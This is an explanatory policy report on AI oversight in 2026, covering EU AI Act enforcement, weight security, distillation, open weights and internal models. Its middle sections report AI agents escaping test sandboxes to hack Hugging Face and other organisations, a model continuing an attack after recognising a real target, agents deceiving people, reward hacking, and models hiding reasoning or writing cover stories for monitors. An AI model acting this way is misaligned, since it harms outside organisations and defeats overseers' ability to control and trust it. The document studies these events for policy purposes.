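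The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not postpone any of these powers. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also expanded the AI Office's role by making it the sole supervisor of most AI products whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. Under the preamble, the Commission should provide enough permanent expert staff, but the staffing level depends on the budget negotiations.

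### Release first, answer later

Under the AI Act, a model stays on the market until the AI Office decides, so a slow decision leaves a dangerous model on sale. A licensing system would keep the model off the market until the regulator decided, so the main effect of a slow decision would be to delay useful products.

The Act gives officials some warning, because a developer must notify them of a large training run and assess risks before release. They can then concentrate on the models that worry them instead of approving every version. But they have to build a case before they can compel a developer to do anything, and the Commission has usually taken a long time to do so. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter,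 within months, but did not impose its first fine under that law until December 2025.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission could move faster in an emergency.

### Four months of enforcement

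The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a first request gets a second one, and risks a fine only if it ignores that too.

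The AI Office's August requests for information went mainly to companies that were not already talking to it. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because officials otherwise learn about a company's unreleased models mostly from the company itself.

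Incident reporting has been uneven. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but the Commission would not say when that report arrived. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. In May, OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a library of code for programmers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on that attack.

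OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent about RubyGems. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a system and leaves it working may not meet the definition, even if the break-in reveals an alarming ability. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This is a serious gap for a regulator that depends on detecting problems early, because near misses can reveal a danger before it causes serious harm.

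On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had been supplying documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. One topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

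By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had only asked questions and was still assessing the replies. It had announced no compulsory evaluation, no measure under Article 93 and no fine. Even if it opens proceedings in December, that will be about five months after the Hugging Face breach. This is quick for the Commission, but OpenAI had a new generation of models within two months of the breach.

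### Staff and access to American models

The Commission told Tech Policy Press in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

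A safety team of about 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, can probably examine a few models closely, but not every new version from every large developer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, therefore wanted the office to concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, who can alert it to a systemic risk or carry out evaluations. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they have limited time for this work.

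Neither a demand for access under Article 92 nor a refusal has become public. ENISA's long wait for Claude Mythos was a different matter because the agency wanted the model for defence and negotiated for it mostly before August. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that requests for access would become mandatory once the new powers applied.

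Evaluations under Article 92 would be mandatory for the developer, but the US government could still block them. If Article 92 had applied during the US order in June and the AI Office had asked to test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law. The AI Act does not resolve such a conflict, and a US company would almost certainly obey its own government.

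### What a recall would achieve

The Act covers anyone who supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If the Commission ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to withdraw a model, the company would have to stop offering it to customers in the EU. Unlike the American order in June, such an order would not require the company to know its users' nationality. A company with large European sales would probably comply rather than risk a fine based on its worldwide turnover. A company with no staff, property or customers to lose in Europe could ignore both the order and the fine.

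A company that obeyed a recall could still run the model outside the EU. Attackers in other countries could still use it against European networks, while European defenders would have lost access to it. A ban on sales would not have kept OpenAI's own agents off the wiki in Graz either. A recall mainly protects people in Europe from harm through their own use of a model, such as dangerous medical advice, and from misuse by customers inside the EU.

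The Commission cannot recall a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. Whether the other duties apply before release is disputed. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers must deal with systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on how its powers apply to models still in testing.

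The Commission has two arguments for applying the Act. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were entirely outside the Act. The exclusion in Article 2 also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting outside the laboratory. However, the Act defines such testing as something a developer arranges, and neither company intended its models to get out. According to Stanciuc, officials may treat the summer's break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research. That could support a fine and binding promises about containment, which would do more good than a recall.

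Open-weight models are fully subject to Article 55 if they pose a systemic risk. But a recall would reach only the developer and the websites that distribute the files, not the copies people have already downloaded. Although the Act otherwise lets companies release first, for these models it has to work before publication, through the duty to assess risk and the threat of a fine.

### Too weak, or too heavy

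Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out to Soares that a developer can respond to a market restriction by switching off the restricted model and using another. He thinks regulators need to prevent the next incident, and suggests they could require a company to disconnect its models from the internet until it has fixed a safety problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the information requests are necessary but not enough. By contrast, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise.

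Benifei is largely right about models on sale, which the Commission could already demand access to, test and restrict. His argument is weaker for models in testing, which caused the incidents that prompted the debate. More staff would not settle whether the Act applies to those models.

The opposite complaint is that Europe's rules make companies hold back their best products. When Meta refused to sign the code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. President Trump has attacked the EU's digital rules more generally. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore harm Europe's trade more than it improved safety, and officials know this when they decide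 how strictly to enforce the rules.

There is some evidence that regulation can keep models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models and blamed unpredictable regulation, though the dispute was mainly about data protection. The evidence so far suggests that regulation has not kept out the most capable models. Nearly all their American developers signed at least the safety chapter of the code and continued to sell in Europe. When Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June, and when Mythos 5.1 went first to American organisations in September, the cause was American policy and Anthropic's coordination with the US government. The cost of complying is also small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

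A recall would change that calculation, since it would be the first time the AI Act itself had taken a frontier model away from Europeans. The Commission has good reason to prefer binding commitments on testing and security, because a company would apply many of them wherever it trains its models. They could therefore reduce risks that a ban on European sales would not.

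## How capabilities leave the organisation that built them

Recalls, licences and access rules depend on a company still controlling its model. Capabilities can escape that control in four ways. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, can act outside the limits its developer set. Someone can steal a model's weights, a competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, or a developer can publish its weights on purpose. A government can still have a misbehaving agent switched off, but it cannot get back weights that people in dozens of countries have downloaded.

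### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The agents got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages in a week and that around 700 were involved in the attack.

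The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes these figures from OpenAI's technical report. According to the same report, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

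OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks and did not stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm that led back to the message board, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that the company had not noticed the hack, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff learned of the escape from Hugging Face's announcement.

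OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one case a model exploited a flaw to copy the answer to a task, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious code that the model had published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.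 The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

The earliest of these intrusions dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. An intrusion could therefore go undetected for about three months, and Anthropic went looking only because another company had failed. Such runs were also so rare that a random check of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have missed all six about 88% of the time.

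Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends). The open connection and the mistaken instructions support that view. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it less well, because in all four of its runs the model recognised that the target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

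Meta then reported that one of its models, told to attack an invented company, had broken into a real one with the same name in another test that Irregular was helping to run. Irregular replied that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Government testers had the same problem. Britain's AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to deceive real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute is now building tighter network controls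 and monitoring that should block an agent before it reaches outside systems. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities will also create more chances for agents to escape, unless it sets a security standard for the places where the tests run.

### Later disclosures and the official response

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and a new procedure for investigating and publishing such cases, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Later that month it emerged that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that one agent had read non-public files and written others on an internal Australian government server. That headline is broader than some of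 the evidence, since OpenAI found that its agents had reached only public information on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's websites and compromised nothing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cites unnamed sources for the number of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining. That number includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents caused no known harm. Companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests can expect large totals. In an experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete its task without escaping, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

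No authority is known to have stopped any of these models. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own servers, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. In September, OpenAI's agents escaped again despite improvements the company had made since July, and it paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

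Officials got involved afterwards, mostly to collect information. Hugging Face alerted the FBI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and joined 14 others in asking it to preserve documents. Australia began a forensic investigation, and members of Congress demanded testimony, according to OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reported that the European Commission looked into the May takeover of the German-language wiki, where agents had left about 18,000 messages. The American bills that would let an official order a shutdown were still proposals.

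### Stolen weights

An agent that breaks into another company usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can stop it by switching it off. If the agent or a human thief copies the weights to another machine, shutting down the original doesn't stop the copy. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out during the three incidents. But an agent with administrator access to its developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents had in July, may be well placed to try.

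*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the American research institute RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
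| 5 | The same agencies in their highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need government help to do so. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop most criminal groups and insiders, but it did not claim that the standard would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

One of Anthropic's measures against theft of model weights is to limit outgoing network traffic, which works because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days if the company limited traffic to a megabyte per second. That gives the security team time to notice the theft, as long as someone is reading the alerts.

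No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly documented. The known leaks came through people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models.

The best-documented recent theft involved secrets about AI infrastructure rather than a model. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with companies in China. He began copying them in 2022, more than three years before the verdict. A prosecution that slow may deter future thefts, but it comes far too late to contain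 a stolen model.

The lack of known cases of stolen model weights is only mildly reassuring. A theft may go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that discovers one may prefer not to announce it. Raviv writes in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, though this is evidence about the company's general security, not the security of its weights.

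### Copying through answers

Distillation trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. It works best for skills that a written answer shows in full, such as solving a programming problem step by step, and the student must already be good enough to learn from the examples. Distillation does not copy the teacher's classifiers or account monitoring.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, which it did not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily generate, so a single account would reveal little. Anthropic said it identified the campaigns from patterns across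 many accounts.

The three companies did not respond to reporters at the time. China's embassy in Washington rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work and had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it does not help establish whether the copying happened. For that, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic, which published totals but not the underlying records.

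The totals also do not show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are tiny compared with pre-training data, but a capable model can improve with very few good examples. All the large developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about permission and scale. It is also about safety, because a copier may reproduce a dangerous skill without adding safeguards.

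The developer has little legal recourse against distillation. Distillation breaches its terms of service, but an American court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in China. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim, because the US Copyright Office does not consider machine-written text protected without enough human control. The developer can close accounts, check identities and hide the model's detailed reasoning so that there is less to copy. Hiding the reasoning also makes oversight harder, because outside researchers lose some of the evidence they use to study how the model behaves.

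### Publishing the weights

OpenAI took unusual care when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared the result with other models. The trained version was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. Nobody can reverse an open-weight release, and users can train away a model's refusals, so this is a better test than checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests. But it measured only what the researchers could achieve that summer, and better tools and training methods may later make the same weights more capable.

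In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. A year earlier Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at about three months. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes the Chinese models as cheaper and almost as good. These comparisons cover only publicly available models, so the lag behind what the leading companies have in their laboratories is longer. The lag may also be longer than average for a particular skill, such as attacking a well-defended network. A government that restricts a closed model gains roughly the length of the lag before open-weight models match it.

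The Hugging Face breach gave supporters of open release a good example. The company's security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the records of the attack. Both refused, because the records contained live attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This meant the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in those records outside the company. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but a company under attack cannot wait for approval.

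Open release has other advantages. Researchers can examine the activations inside an open model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments, while users of a hosted model see only its answers. Competition from free models holds down prices. Users also depend less on a few companies and on the government with authority over them. When Fable 5 went offline in June, a business running an open-weight model on its own servers could keep working. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions an open letter that summer on the importance of open-weight models.

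Attackers benefit from the same independence. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

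Both supporters and opponents of open weights can cite this finding. Attackers also got hold of hosted models, so a ban on open weights would still have left them with models to use. However, a provider that discovers resold access can close the account, while nobody can cut off a person running a downloaded model at home. The finding also concerns only ordinary attacks. Software patches would be no defence if an open-weight model gave real help with a biological weapon.

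Developers often justify releasing a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and the internet. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equivalent. But each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every one passes, and over several releases the total increase can become large without any reviewer having approved it. To prevent this, a government would have to set a fixed limit on the abilities of open models and judge each release against it.

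Delaying the release of a model's weights is less drastic than banning it. The developer could offer the model on its own servers for some months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights once defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find. The public would still get the benefits of openness, but later. However, a delay in one country does little if developers elsewhere publish at once, and the leading open-weight developers are outside American and European jurisdiction.

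### What authority remains afterwards

A government that has lost control of a capability may still be able to act against the developer, the companies that host the model, the owners of the chips it runs on, or the people who use it.

| What has happened | Developer | Hosts and chip owners | Users or copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has broken out, but its weights have not | Order a shutdown, demand records, impose fines | Cut off the computers it runs on | Usually nobody to act against except the developer |
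| Someone has stolen the weights | Penalise poor security and require better | Cut off the thief, if the computers are within reach | Prosecute the thief |
| A competitor has distilled the model | Require identity checks and closure of accounts | Refuse to run or sell the copy | Sue or sanction the copier |
| The developer has published the weights | Stop further distribution and future releases | Remove the files, refuse to run them | Prosecute harmful use |

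These powers exist only where a law provides them, and the law usually doesn't apply abroad. Where it does apply, an agent that has broken out is the easiest case to deal with, because one company still has the only copy of the model. But a shutdown order is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. Before the July breach, warning signs reached an internal team at OpenAI in late May and the on-call staff on 27 June. A regulator could have acted on them only if the company had passed them on.

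Once copies of a model are in circulation, the websites and cloud companies that host them become more important. A website can remove the files, although people who downloaded them can share them elsewhere. Large cloud companies can refuse to run a forbidden model, which makes it harder to offer to millions of people. But these companies may not know what a customer is running, and checking would mean looking into the private work of customers who have done nothing wrong.

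Governments can use chip owners to control the training of frontier models more easily than the running of copies. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and officials can hope to find that many in one place. Running a copy takes far fewer. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and smaller models run on a laptop. An authority that controlled enough chips could stop a hostile organisation from running thousands of copies at once, leaving aside smuggled chips, but it could not find every server running a single copy.

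Prosecuting users is slow, as it is for other crimes, and works only if the police can identify and reach the offender. Against a hostile state or an anonymous attacker abroad, the government can only prepare the targets. Agencies can test a closed model early and tell hospitals, banks and power companies what an open one will probably be able to do some months later. Those organisations then have until the open models catch up to install their patches. Anthropic's partners had already found in June that installing patches was among the slowest parts of the work.

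## Oversight of models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a new model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. Rules that apply at release do not cover this internal use. The European Commission cannot recall a model that was never on the market, and the White House's voluntary review begins only when a developer asks for it. Regulators may therefore know less about the most capable models than about others.

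### Building the next model

The most important internal use is building the next model. Developers have their models write and test code, run experiments, produce training examples and grade other models' answers. Through this work, a fault in one model can reach its successor. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers and trained a second model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before that training. The numbers contained no reference to owls, so a person checking the training data would have found nothing wrong. A model that had learned to misbehave passed on some of its misbehaviour in the same way. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same starting model, which is more likely within one company than between rivals.

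Internal use of AI can also speed up a company's research. If it doubled the pace, a regulator that gets a report every three months would miss what used to be six months of progress between reports. The public models the regulator can test would also fall further behind the company's best.

Requiring a strict licence to release a model would not solve these problems and could make them worse. A company could avoid the licence review by keeping its best model for its own research and selling only what the model helped to make.

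### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

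They gave two technical reasons. The first was that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, also teaches the model to cheat when cheating earns more reward. The second was that some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

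OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training one recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how often the models evaded control. The most worried employees may have been the most willing to talk. But both companies have published reports of models escaping from tests, and neither disputed in its reply that its internal models are far more capable than its public ones.

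The employees were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would keep the models away from attackers, but rules that take effect at release would not apply to them.

### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

Eleven days later, the two companies disclosed something that unreleased models had already done. Encryption protects bank logins and private messages by forcing an eavesdropper to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. Nobody has proved that the problems behind commonly used methods must be hard, but cryptographers trust these methods because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed.

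On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The remedy is to switch to "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

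By then the public had heard several confusing announcements. On 30 November Anthropic had published unrelated research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, which outside cryptographers did not consider a practical threat. On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

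Outsiders could not tell whether the secret findings only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the standards completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Experts therefore guessed at the answer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one of them worked backwards from the NSA's guidance and inferred a possible attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web relies on. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. A US official assured reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

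| Decision | Who made it | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Test unreleased models on cryptography | Each company | The joint statement, months later |
| Tell the US government | Each company | The joint statement and the agencies' announcement |
| Warn the public on 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | A warning that named no broken algorithm |
| Withhold the algorithms, methods and dates | The companies, in consultation with the government | Nothing that would let them check the findings |
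| Pause further research | The companies, reportedly at the NSA's request | Anonymous accounts, which the NSA has disputed |

If the companies had kept quiet, no public body would have had a reliable way to learn what their models had done. Government testers see an unreleased model only if the developer offers it. The NSA, which employs many mathematicians, may already have known about the weaknesses, as Soghoian suggests, but it would not have known that a company's model could find them too. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but only after the United States briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

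The case also shows a limit of keeping a model inside the company. A mathematical attack can be written down, and anyone who understands it can use it without the model, even after the company switches the model off.

### The NSA's first look

The government then tried to control the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing such sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), on 8 December the NSA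 disputed the reports of a pause and denied that it was slowing AI.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. But the joint statement also warned that laboratories in other countries do it too. Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

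The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. If it saw each finding first, it could warn the public sooner, or exploit a weakness before anyone else knew of it. Soghoian would prefer the civilian standards agency, NIST, to speak for the government, and wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. NIST is a better choice for informing the public because it has no code-breaking mission. But its statement of 3 December named no algorithms and did not seem to cover the secret findings.

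### The White House Accord

One federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers models before release. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September, after the summer's agent breaches. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later accounts list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

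The two-page text, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises, asks companies to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
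3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

Large banks organise their risk management in much the same way. Because the first layer includes "training", it covers models that the company may never release.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration. Stan lists the commitments:

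| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check. Each company also writes its own standards, so six auditors could approve six quite different levels of safety. The published commitments do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, which internal models the auditor may examine, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results.

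Semafor calls the Accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concluded that the United States was sticking with self-regulation.

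A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could easily pursue a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. But nobody has tested whether a pledge to the president counts as a claim to consumers, and the Accord's vague wording would make most breaches hard to prove.

### The Super Intelligence Force

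The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, agreed the timetable. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the FTC; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. Other members include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

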